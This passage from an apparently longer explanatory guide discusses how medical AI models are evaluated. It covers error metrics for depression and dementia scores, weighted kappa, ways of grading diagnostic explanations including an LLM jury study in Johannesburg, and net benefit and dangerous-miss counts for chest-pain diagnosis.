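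The same problem affects cognitive test scores. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) runs from 0 to 30, and lower scores mean worse cognition. *Predicting Cognitive Decline* (2025) reports an RMSE of 2.77 for a system that estimated MMSE scores from speech. *PROCESS-2* (2026) reports 3.87 for DistilBERT, a small language model, on a different collection of recordings in which 174 people had MMSE scores. The first system isn't necessarily better. Guessing the mean score for everyone gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true scores, so the same RMSE is less impressive when the scores vary less.

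### Larger errors for the sickest patients

Models trained to minimize average error tend to predict scores near the middle of the scale, which can leave the largest errors at the ends. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, 2026) trained a language model to predict PHQ-9 scores from people's first week of conversation with a mental health chatbot, and tested it on 422 users. The researchers work for the company that makes the chatbot.

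| True severity | Users | Placed in the correct band | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 3% | 6.43 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 57% | 3.13 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 50% | 3.37 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 45% | 3.12 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 40% | 5.04 |

The overall MAE was 3.98. Judging from the spread of scores, guessing 16 for everyone would have given an MAE of about 5. At the cut-off of 10, the model had a recall of 92% and a specificity of 64%. The constant guess would have flagged everyone, giving a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

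Tieleman and colleagues also report a macro-MAE of 4.22, which is the unweighted average of the MAEs for the five severity bands. In the earlier example, the model that always answers 4 would have a macro-MAE of 7, and the model that is always 3 points too high would have a macro-MAE of 3, so this measure ranks the better model first. Like any macro-average, it is less stable when a band contains few patients.

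*Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment* (2025) found a similar pattern for dementia. The overall MAE on the MMSE was 3.7. Errors were larger for people with severe impairment, but they made up only 5.7% of the test set, so their errors had little effect on the average.

Researchers sometimes reduce the influence of severe cases on purpose. *MA-DLE* (2026), which estimates depression from speech, trained its model with a formula that squares small errors but not large ones, on the grounds that a few "outlier" participants with PHQ-8 scores above 15 made training unstable. This can be sensible for training, but 27 of the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants scored 15 or more, and they are the people a screening program most needs to find.

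### Small errors on the wrong side of a cut-off

Neither MAE nor RMSE accounts for the screening cut-off. Predicting 9 for a patient who scores 11 is an error of only 2 points, but it changes the screening result from positive to negative. An error of 8 points, such as predicting 12 for a patient who scores 20, leaves the result unchanged.

The model with the lowest average error can still be mediocre at screening. In *HiMA-MDD*, Chen and Peng (2026) compared six ways of using the same language model on 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their own method divides the symptoms among several copies of the model and has another copy check the results.

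| Method | MAE | Accuracy at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.91 | 71% |
| Request with three examples | 3.77 | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3.43 | 74% |
| MDAgents | 3.06 | 80% |
| AgentMental | 3.06 | 77% |
| HiMA-MDD | 3.97 | 86% |

HiMA-MDD had the highest error and the highest accuracy. The test was small, and HiMA-MDD's lead in accuracy over MDAgents came from only two more correct screening decisions. On 56 other interviews, HiMA-MDD did better on both measures, with an MAE of 3.96 and an accuracy of 80%. After the researchers used labeled interviews to correct its symptom scores, its MAE fell to 3.41 and its accuracy rose to 84%.

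Training a model to miss fewer cases can raise its average error. In an experiment with computer-generated counseling sessions, Wu, Li and He added a penalty for predicting a score below 10 when the true score was 10 or more. The share of positive cases that the model missed fell by 40.4%, but MAE rose by 5.0%, so choosing between the two versions by MAE alone would have favored the one without the penalty.

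Reducing a prediction to one number can also hide how uncertain it is. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to a score of 8 and a 40% chance to a score of 13. The average is 10, a positive screen, but the most likely score is 8, a negative one. *DepressLLM* (2025) instead adds up the model's probabilities for every score at or above the cut-off, which here gives a 40% chance of a positive screen. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate AUC or check calibration.

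### High correlation with poor agreement

Many studies also report Pearson's correlation (r), which measures how closely the predicted and true scores follow a straight line. It can be high even when the two scores differ. Suppose five patients have true scores of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and a model predicts exactly half of each: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the MAE is 6 points. Three patients have true scores of 10 or more, but the model predicts a score that high for only one of them.

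R² as defined above is −0.38 for this model. Some papers use R² to mean the square of the correlation, which is 1 here, so readers need to check which formula a paper used.

A Bland–Altman plot shows each patient's predicted score minus the true score, plotted against the average of the two. The mean difference, or bias, shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits if they follow a normal distribution.

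The differences for the five patients are −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10. The bias is −6 points and the limits are roughly −12 and 0. The points slope steadily downward because the model underestimates severe depression more than mild depression. With a slope like this, the two limits are a poor summary, and adding 6 points to every prediction would make the mildest scores too high and leave the most severe too low.

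The concordance correlation coefficient combines correlation and agreement in a single number:

Concordance = (2 × covariance) ÷ [variance of predictions + variance of true scores + (difference between their means)²]

The concordance correlation coefficient is 1 only if every prediction equals the true score, and it is 0 for any model that gives every patient the same answer. For the five patients, it is (2 × 16) ÷ (8 + 32 + 36) = 0.42. Like correlation and R², it tends to be higher when the patients vary more, so testing the same model on a more varied group can raise its score.

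### How bias changes who gets flagged

Lin's study shows how much bias can matter in practice. It applied 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method, drawn from 11 freely available models, to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 for a positive screen. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

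Combinations flagged different numbers of people mostly because their bias differed. Around the middle of the range, a combination flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of overestimation. In versions that asked the model to answer with the letters A to D, just reversing the order of the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

Lin used 40 participants with known scores to estimate the average error of each combination that ranked those participants reasonably well, then subtracted that error from the combination's predictions for everyone else. Accuracy at the cut-off rose from 61% to 75%, but median recall fell from 83% to 39%. This is probably because many of the models overestimated mild depression more than severe depression, so subtracting the same amount from everyone pushed many depressed participants below 10. Choosing a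 new threshold that kept at least 80% of the positive cases among the 40 participants gave a recall of 78% and an accuracy of 68%.

These models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning, so newer and larger models may be less sensitive to such choices.

### Severity grades and weighted kappa

MAE assumes that every step on a scale is the same size. This is reasonable for blood pressure but doubtful for severity grades, which are ordinal, meaning that their order is meaningful but the distances between them may not be. Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, studied language models on one such scale, which runs from 1 (not ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill patients). MAE counts the difference between not ill (1) and possibly ill (2) as one point,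 the same as the difference between mildly ill (3) and moderately ill (4).

Questionnaire totals have the same weakness because they add up ordinal answers. They can also hide errors on individual items. If a model rates a patient's sleep problems 3 points too high and feelings of worthlessness 3 points too low, the two errors cancel out in the total. Errors in the same direction add up. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* reports an MAE of 0.7 to 1.0 for each item of a ten-item depression scale. If every item were off by that much, the error in a patient's total could be anywhere from 0 to about 10 points.

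Weighted kappa measures agreement between grades while giving partial credit for near misses. The researcher chooses a penalty for each size of disagreement, then calculates:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

A weighted kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Linear weights penalize a two-grade disagreement twice as much as a one-grade disagreement, and quadratic weights penalize it four times as much. Ordinary kappa, which Chen and Peng report for their yes-or-no screening decisions, penalizes all disagreements equally.

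The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Tieleman and colleagues' model placed 183 of the 422 users in the correct severity band. It was one band off for 187, two off for 49 and three off for 3. Their full table of true and predicted bands gives these values:

| Type of kappa | Value |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.25 |
| Linear weights | 0.44 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.61 |

A paper that reports "a kappa of 0.61" without naming the weights could therefore make agreement look much better than another standard set of weights would. Linear and quadratic weights also both treat the step from 1 to 2 like the step from 3 to 4, so they don't solve the problem of unequal steps. A researcher can set different penalties for particular mistakes, such as calling a severe case mild, but has to justify them.

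### Error in the questionnaire itself

The "true" score is also a measurement. If the same person answers a questionnaire twice in a few days, the totals will often differ even if the depression hasn't changed. The standard error of measurement estimates the size of this random variation:

Standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated tests of people whose condition is stable. If the standard deviation is 6 points and the reliability is 0.84, the standard error is 6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points. A model that predicted everyone's long-run average score exactly would still have an RMSE of about 2.4 and an MAE of about 1.9 when compared with a single questionnaire. A reduction in MAE from 2.0 to 1.9 would therefore be little reason to prefer one model, and an MAE of 0.5 would suggest that the answers had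 leaked.

Some questionnaire answers are wrong for other reasons. Tieleman and colleagues used a language model to compare 750 chatbot users' PHQ-9 answers with their conversations. The model found direct contradictions, such as a user reporting no sleep problems and then describing some, in 10.1% of all cases and 33.3% of those with minimal scores. About 7% of users gave the same answer to every question. The chatbot model's large errors for people with minimal scores may therefore come partly from the questionnaire answers, although the language model that looked for contradictions could also have been wrong.

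An interview can also make a score too easy to predict. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) distinguishes interviews with direct questions about depression symptoms from interviews about a person's life history. If an interviewer asks about sleep, appetite and mood, a model can estimate the score largely by copying the answers. A low error on such an interview is weak evidence that the model would recognize depression in an ordinary conversation.

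Measurement error matters even more when a doctor wants to know whether a patient is improving. Tieleman and colleagues note that a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 is generally considered clinically meaningful, but their model's MAE is 3.98, which is nearly as large. If the errors in two predictions are independent, the RMSE of the change between them is about 1.4 times that of a single prediction. Errors that stay the same for a given patient would cancel out, so the model might track change better than this suggests. Testing this would require data from people who completed the questionnaire more than once.

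## Why these measures cannot judge an explanation

Accuracy, AUC, top-k accuracy, MAE and the other measures described so far use only a model's final answer, so any explanation the model gives has no effect on its score.

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain after a long flight, a swollen calf and a clear chest X-ray, and the reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. Two models rank it first, each with a probability of 0.8, but give different explanations.

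| | Explanation |
|---|---|
| First model | The swollen calf suggests a clot, and the clear X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely. |
| Second model | The swollen calf makes a clot unlikely, and the clear X-ray suggests pneumonia. |

The first explanation is reasonable, because a clot in a leg vein can make the calf swell and then travel to the lungs. The second gets both findings backward and supports a disease that the model didn't diagnose. But both answers count as true positives, each with a reciprocal rank of 1 and a squared error of 0.04 in the Brier score. A researcher has to score the explanations to tell the two answers apart.

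### Right answers with faulty explanations

Models sometimes give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found flaws in the explanations given by a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, even though its answers were as accurate as experts'.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, looked at explanations sentence by sentence. They gave 186 hospital progress notes to GPT-3.5 and asked for diagnoses with reasons. Human raters saw more than slight evidence of a faulty reasoning step in 215 of the 828 sentences (26%). Misreadings of the note (6%) and wrong medical facts (7%) were much less common, so the model made more errors connecting facts than stating them. These figures cover explanations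 of both right and wrong diagnoses.

Both models are now old, but more recent studies also suggest that a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it can differ in quality. In a study of diagnostic uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues showed medical experts the output of a model trained on diagnostic criteria. The experts' diagnoses hardly became more accurate, but the accuracy of one group's explanations rose by 14.6%. Scoring only the diagnoses would not have shown this improvement.

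HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers the study of 21 models by Rao and colleagues mentioned earlier. The models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. To reflect this, the researchers combined accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning into one score, calculated as the area of a polygon. The score covers more than the accuracy of the final diagnosis, but it can't establish whether a particular explanation is sound.

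However, one large study of newer models suggests that good diagnoses usually come with good explanations. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 3,033 diagnoses and their explanations from 1 to 5. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by 3 points or more. If those scores are right, a correct diagnosis with a terrible explanation is now very rare. But that depends on how well language models can judge an explanation.

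### Comparing an explanation with a reference text

The easiest way to score an explanation is to measure its similarity to one that an expert wrote. The word-overlap measures used to match disease names can do this, but they work even worse on explanations than on names.

Suppose the expert's explanation is identical to the first model's: "The swollen calf suggests a clot, and the clear X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely." ROUGE-1 recall counts how many of these 13 words also appear in another explanation. ROUGE-L recall counts only the longest series of them that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

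| Explanation | Sound? | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swollen calf makes a clot unlikely, and the clear X-ray suggests pneumonia. | No | 13/13 = 1.00 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| Leg swelling points to deep vein thrombosis; lungs look normal on imaging. | Yes | 0/13 = 0 | 0/13 = 0 |

The reversed explanation gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it has the same words as the expert's in a different order. The second explanation makes the same argument as the expert's, since deep vein thrombosis is a clot in a leg vein, but it scores 0.

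Croxford and colleagues compared ten automated measures with human ratings of 768 diagnoses made by GPT-3.5. The rating criteria included whether the diagnoses were plausible and specific and whether any were missing. The table shows each measure's rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) with the ratings. UMLS is a standard medical vocabulary.

| Measure | What it uses | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
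| SapBERT score | Embeddings trained on UMLS | 0.185 |
| UMLS Scorer | Embeddings of linked UMLS concepts | 0.137 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared words in the same order | 0.113 |
| clinicalBERT score | Embeddings trained on hospital notes | 0.067 |
| CUI F-score | Shared UMLS concept codes | 0.060 |
| PubMedBERT score | Embeddings trained on research abstracts | 0.017 |
| COMET | A model trained to score text | −0.033 |
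| COMET, trained further on similar notes | The same | −0.077 |
| clinicalBART score | The probability of the output given the reference | −0.171 |
| clinicalBLEURT | A scoring model trained further on clinical notes | −0.176 |

None of these correlations is strong enough to be useful, and four measures tended to give lower scores to outputs that the raters preferred. None was significantly better than ROUGE-L.

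This is only indirect evidence about explanations. Croxford and colleagues had to leave explanations out of the comparison because they had no reference explanations, and that lack is itself a serious obstacle to using these measures. But a measure that can barely identify a good list of diagnoses is unlikely to do better with explanations, which can be worded in many more ways.

Even when reference explanations exist, a model's explanations can become more similar to them just by copying their style. Zhou and colleagues trained four models on annotated explanations. On average, BERTScore, which compares embeddings, rose by 96.7%, and METEOR, which counts matching words, rose by 119.4%. The models' accuracy at identifying the reasons for a diagnosis rose by only between 25.3% and 43.8%, though these percentages are only roughly comparable because the measures have different scales. Clinicians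 also rated the explanations higher after training, with correctness scores moving from mostly 2–3 out of 5 to mostly 3–4. The explanations did improve, but some of the gain in text similarity probably came from imitating the form of the references.

Working doctors' notes make even worse references. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tried to use such measures at a Swiss hospital to score the diagnoses and treatment plans of six small models. The doctors' notes were terse and full of local abbreviations, so ROUGE found few shared words even when the meaning was the same. Comparing embeddings was also unreliable because the models structured their answers differently from the notes.

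The researchers gave up on automated metrics and asked three clinicians to rate six models' answers to ten neurology cases for seven qualities, including logical reasoning. No model reached an average of "satisfied" on any of the seven. Even this small test required 180 readings.

### Checking for the patient's own facts

*Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* (Liu and Kolachalama, 2026) describes another method, which needs no reference explanation. It measures how much of the patient's information appears in the model's explanation. The program, EntQA, extracts medical terms from the case and from the model's response. It counts two terms as a match if their embeddings have a similarity above 0.7 and they share enough words. The main score is the fraction of terms in the patient's background that have a match in the response.

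In one example, a very short-sighted man who had cataract surgery two years ago suddenly loses vision in one eye without pain. The model correctly diagnosed a detached retina. Its explanation mentioned everything in the background except the emergency room and scored 0.875. Several responses that scored between about 0.5 and 0.62 gave the wrong diagnosis. Some ignored the two-year gap and blamed an infection after surgery.

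Liu and Kolachalama tested the measure on seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, using five sets of medical exam questions. Models that answered more questions correctly also had higher average scores, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.93. Larger models tend to be both more accurate and more thorough, which would explain these correlations. But the score barely predicted whether an individual answer was correct, with correlations of only 0.01 to 0.09.

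That isn't necessarily a flaw in EntQA. If good answers can come with bad explanations, a good measure of explanations shouldn't simply follow accuracy. A better test would compare the scores with clinicians' ratings of the same explanations, but the study compared them only with accuracy and model size.

A more serious problem is that EntQA checks only whether an explanation mentions a fact, not how it uses the fact. Both explanations of the pulmonary embolism mention the swollen calf and the clear X-ray but not the chest pain or the flight. If those are the four terms in the patient's background, both score 0.5. Liu and Kolachalama acknowledge that an explanation can cover most of the facts and still be wrong. The score also gives "emergency room" as much weight as extreme short-sightedness, a major risk factor for a detached retina. An invented symptom doesn't lower the score. EntQA is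 more useful for listing the facts that an explanation left out.

### Grading the reasoning with a rubric

A person or an LLM judge can also grade the reasoning against a rubric. Unlike a word count, a competent judge should notice that the second explanation of the embolism is backward.

In *MedConsultBench* (2026), an LLM judge rates the soundness of a model's diagnostic reasoning by scoring its explanation 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four items. Two clinicians grade the same explanations with the same rubric as a check on the judge. *Benchmarking medical reasoning in large language models* describes a more detailed approach, in which experts write out their reasoning and a judge compares the model's steps with theirs. This can reveal where an explanation goes wrong. But there is often more than one good way to reach a diagnosis, so a judge that follows the expert's steps too closely may penalize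 a sound alternative.

Judges do well on simpler questions about a text. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten language models voted on whether a summary of a patient's record contained particular facts. Their chance-corrected agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. But a judge can find a fact by reading the summary, and needs medical judgment to decide whether that fact supports a diagnosis.

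A rubric can also be too easy. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), physicians graded how well a model presented its diagnostic reasoning. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model got a perfect score in 78 of 80 cases, well ahead of the doctors in the study. This is good evidence that the model could write explanations that meet the rubric's criteria. But when nearly every score is perfect, the rubric can't distinguish this model from a better one or reveal faults outside its criteria.

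### The jury study in South Africa

Bassett and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether language models can grade diagnostic reasoning, at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases, wrote their own diagnoses and reasoning, and then scored one model's answer to each case from 1 to 5. The score for clinical reasoning measured how closely the model's explanation matched the panel's.

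A "jury" of three language models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same answers, and the researchers averaged their scores. A second set of human panels rescored 30 of the answers. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) compared both sets of scores with those of the first panels. The table shows the results for clinical reasoning, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

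| | LLM jury | Second human panels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers compared | About 300 | 30 |
| Rank correlation with first panels | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.72) | 0.31 (−0.11 to 0.61) |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Average difference from first panels | 1.0 point lower | 0.7 points lower |

The jury ranked the explanations much more like the first panels than the second panels did. The 0.31 is very uncertain because the second panels rescored only 30 answers, but the jury was also clearly closer to the first panels on those 30. Averaging three scores can't explain much of the jury's lead, since the three models individually had correlations of 0.59 to 0.64.

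The jury's scores were much less reliable as absolute numbers. They were about a point lower than the panels' on a five-point scale, so the researchers fitted a curve to adjust them. This reduced the typical error (RMSE) from 1.5 points to 1.05 but hardly changed the correlation. The adjustment also treats the panels' scores as correct, and there are good reasons to doubt some of them.

The low agreement between panels is one such reason. If both sets of panels were equally reliable and their errors were unrelated, even a perfect judge would correlate with the first panels at only about √0.31 = 0.56. The jury's correlation was higher, at 0.66. Agreement between the panels may have been unusually low on the 30 answers, or the first panels may have been more reliable because they had seen the full cases. The jury could also have matched the first panels by responding to something other than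 the quality of the reasoning.

The jury's reasoning scores may reflect the diagnosis rather than the explanation. The first panels usually gave a high reasoning score when they gave a high diagnosis score, and the correlations among their scores for diagnosis, reasoning and patient safety were between 0.68 and 0.77. A judge that ignored the explanation and repeated the panel's diagnosis score would therefore have matched the reasoning scores at least as well as the jury did. The jury may still have considered the explanations, but its correlation of 0.66 is weak evidence that it can tell good reasoning from bad when the diagnosis is correct.

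The two papers also differ on whether the jury saw the panel's reasoning. Rouillard and colleagues write that the jury received it along with the panel's diagnoses, while Bassett and colleagues write that the jury had no access to it. If the second account is right, the jurors had to score how well an explanation matched reasoning they hadn't read, with little to rely on except the diagnosis.

A model that names a different disease from the panel can hardly match the panel's reasoning, so the diagnosis and reasoning scores would be closely related however the model reached its answer. The correlation of 0.85 between them therefore does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although Bassett and colleagues conclude that it does. A more convincing test would give the jury correct diagnoses with deliberately faulty explanations, like the one for the pulmonary embolism, and check whether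 the reasoning scores fall.

The human scores have problems too. In one published example, a patient had sudden weakness on the right side and trouble speaking. The panel diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery because the CT scan showed no bleeding. The model made the same diagnosis but wrote only that a CT scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without giving the result. The panel gave the model's explanation 5 out of 5, even though it left out the finding that separates the two main kinds of stroke. In another case, a panel lowered a model's safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, which the model had included.

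Some of the panels' own diagnoses may also have been wrong. The hospital's most senior panels reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the first panels disagreed most. When the researchers used the senior panels' diagnoses as the reference, nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels. These were unusual cases, and the senior panels could see both sets of diagnoses. But if a panel's diagnosis is wrong, a model that does not make the same mistake loses marks on reasoning.

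The jury and the second panels also received no case details, such as test results or the patient's history. If a model had invented a low oxygen level to support its diagnosis, neither could have checked this against the record. Giving the judge the whole case would fix this but would make grading slower and more expensive.

### Correct, persuasive and faithful explanations

When people call an explanation good, they may mean that it is medically correct, persuasive, or faithful to how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

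A medically correct explanation gets the patient's facts right and draws reasonable conclusions from them. A persuasive one convinces the reader, which may depend more on clear writing and a confident tone than on medical correctness. A faithful one gives the real causes of the model's answer, even if they are bad reasons. "I diagnosed an embolism because the note says 'rule out PE'" would be faithful if that phrase had caused the answer, even though the phrase is not good evidence of an embolism.

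Faithfulness is the hardest to assess because it can't be judged from the text alone. Liu and Kolachalama's test prompted the models to choose an answer first and then explain it, so the written explanation could not have helped them choose. It might still describe the real causes of the choice, or it might be a plausible argument made up afterward. Reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer, but it may still leave out something important.

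GPT-5 can solve some NEJM cases from their first 40 words. If it were given a full case and cited a biopsy result near the end to explain its diagnosis, the explanation could be medically perfect even if the model would have given the same answer without the biopsy. In Hager and colleagues' study, the order of the test results influenced the answers, but no doctor would expect an explanation to mention that order.

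A researcher can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the case and running the model again. If the model attributes its diagnosis of an embolism to the swollen calf, the researcher can edit the record so that the calf is normal. If the model still gives embolism a probability of 0.8, the calf probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. This does not prove the explanation unfaithful, because the other findings may be enough to support the diagnosis on their own.

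The table shows which properties each method can assess.

| Method | Medically correct | Persuasive | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, F1, AUC, top-k measures, MAE | No | No | No |
| Similarity to a reference explanation | Weakly | No | No |
| Share of the patient's facts mentioned | Only whether facts are missing | No | No |
| Rubric with a physician or LLM judge | Yes, if the judge is competent and has the record | Partly | No |
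| Asking doctors whether the explanation changed their minds | No | Yes | No |
| Changing the case and asking again | No | No | Partly |

Bassett and colleagues used their reasoning scores as a proxy for interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's decisions. But the scores measure how closely a model's explanation agrees with a panel's. A model could reach its diagnosis in a different way and still write the same explanation as the panel.

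### When a reliable answer is enough

The explanation may not matter if the diagnosis is right. Doctors already use many tools that give no reasons. For example, ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumors, gives only a probability, and a doctor can use it sensibly after seeing how well it performed on similar patients. Most people would prefer a model that correctly diagnosed 99% of similar patients to one that was right 80% of the time and whose diagnoses came with excellent explanations.

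This argument is strongest when the test closely matches the patients and the way doctors will use the model. It is weaker when the model moves to a hospital that doesn't share the first one's recording errors, such as coding "rule out PE" as a pulmonary embolism. Accuracy at the first hospital wouldn't reveal that the model had learned such an error, but a faithful explanation would.

An average score can't identify which answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a doctor still has to decide whether a particular patient's diagnosis is among the 10% that are wrong. If the model's explanation says the patient's X-ray was clear, the doctor can check the X-ray, and if it shows an abnormality, the diagnosis needs another look.

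Treatment can also depend on what caused the condition. A patient whose pulmonary embolism was caused by cancer usually needs blood thinners for longer than one who had a clot after surgery. An answer that gave either cause would match "pulmonary embolism", but one that wrongly attributed the clot to surgery could lead a doctor to stop treatment too early and miss the cancer.

These benefits depend on the explanation being correct or faithful. An explanation that is only persuasive may be worse than none, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking.

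## Why a correct diagnosis need not help a patient

A diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. A model has clinical utility if using it leads to better decisions or better health than not using it.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a hospital patient with a pulmonary embolism who improves and then gets worse. The doctors suspect that the medication isn't working. An AI model that has scanned the patient's records correctly points instead to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. An automated metric would already give the model full marks, but the patient benefits only if a doctor reads the suggestion, believes it and changes the treatment, and the new treatment works.

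In the running example of 1,000 patients with chest pain, the model flags 40 of the 50 pulmonary embolisms. Suppose the doctors would have found 32 of those 40 anyway. The model can then help only the other 8 patients. If the doctors ignore the flags for 3 of those patients, and treatment comes too late for 1 more, 4 people benefit. The model's recall is 80%, but it improves the outcome for only 8% of the patients with an embolism. Its 50 false alarms may also lead to scans that expose people to radiation and make other patients wait.

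### Net benefit

Net benefit deals with one part of this problem, which is that a missed clot and an unnecessary scan aren't equally bad. It starts from the doctor's decision whether to scan. A doctor will scan a patient who probably has a clot and won't scan one who almost certainly doesn't. The threshold probability is the risk in between at which scanning and not scanning seem equally good.

Suppose a doctor's threshold is 2%. Among 100 patients with exactly that risk, 2 have a clot and 98 don't. If scanning all of them is neither better nor worse than scanning none, the good done by finding 2 clots must equal the harm done by 98 unnecessary scans. One unnecessary scan therefore does 2/98, or 1/49, as much harm as finding a clot does good. This fraction is the odds of the threshold probability, and it becomes the weight on false positives:

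Net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × [threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)]

If doctors scan only the patients the model flags, the net benefit at a 2% threshold is 40/1,000 − (50/1,000 × 1/49) = 0.039. If they scan everyone, they find all 50 clots but do 950 unnecessary scans, so the net benefit is 50/1,000 − (950/1,000 × 1/49) = 0.031. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

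| Threshold | Unnecessary scans worth doing to find one clot | Scan flagged patients | Scan everyone | Scan nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Up to 99 | 0.0395 | 0.0404 | 0 |
| 2% | Up to 49 | 0.0390 | 0.0306 | 0 |
| 10% | Up to 9 | 0.0344 | −0.0556 | 0 |
| 50% | Up to 1 | −0.0100 | −0.9000 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. At the 2% threshold, using the model instead of scanning everyone is equivalent to finding about 8 more clots per 1,000 patients with no extra unnecessary scans.

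At a threshold of 1%, however, scanning everyone is slightly better than using the model. The model leaves 910 patients unflagged, 10 of whom have a clot. Scanning them as well would mean 900 unnecessary scans, or 90 for each clot found. A 1% threshold means accepting up to 99, so the extra scans are worthwhile, though they would not be for a doctor who would accept only 49. Scanning everyone and using the model are equally good at a threshold of 1.1%, the share of unflagged patients who have a clot. Using the model is better than scanning nobody at any threshold below 44.4%, the model's precision.

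Net benefit can also distinguish between models with the same F1. The model in this example, Model A, has the same F1 as Model B, which found 30 clots with 25 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, Model A's net benefit is 0.034 and Model B's is 0.027. Model B has the higher net benefit only if the threshold is above about 29%.

A model can have an excellent AUC and still add little net benefit. ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, had an AUC of 0.91. At its 10% cutoff, it flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumors among 894 women, for a net benefit of about 0.44. Treating every tumor as malignant would have had a net benefit of about 0.43, because almost half were malignant. The model could be far more useful in a clinic where most tumors are benign.

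### Choosing the threshold

Someone has to set the threshold by deciding how many unnecessary scans are worth doing to find one more clot. Hospital records can show how often a scan finds a clot and how often the scan's dye causes a bad reaction, but no dataset contains the answer. It may be different for a pregnant patient, who has more reason to avoid radiation, or for a hospital with one scanner and a long queue. One hospital could choose 1% and another 2%, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

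Researchers therefore often plot net benefit across a range of thresholds in a decision curve. Readers can find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and see which strategy has the highest net benefit there. If a model gives probabilities, its cutoff for flagging a patient changes with the threshold. The model in the example answers only yes or no, so its flags stay the same at every threshold.

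Net benefit still leaves out most of the steps between a diagnosis and a healthier patient. It assumes that doctors scan every flagged patient and nobody else. It counts every clot equally, although a large one is more dangerous than a tiny one, and it doesn't measure whether the treatment works. It also requires a test set with a realistic proportion of patients who don't have the disease, because only they can produce false positives.

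### Missed emergencies in EDBench-CP

A simpler way to account for unequal errors is to report the worst ones separately. Wu and colleagues did this in EDBench-CP, a test built on real emergency chest-pain records. Of the 400 visits they sampled, 139 had a time-critical main diagnosis: heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, collapsed lung or cardiac tamponade (fluid pressing on the heart). They counted a dangerous miss whenever the LLM judge scored the model's answer for one of these visits 1 or 2 out of 5. They also added up the price of every test the model requested, using rates from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people.

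| Model | Mean score (1–5) | Dangerous misses | Median cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5% | $374 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | 25.9% | $420 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 34.5% | $332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | $341 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6% | $328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4% | $425 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3% | $419 |
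| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0% | $389 |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | 45.3% | $326 |

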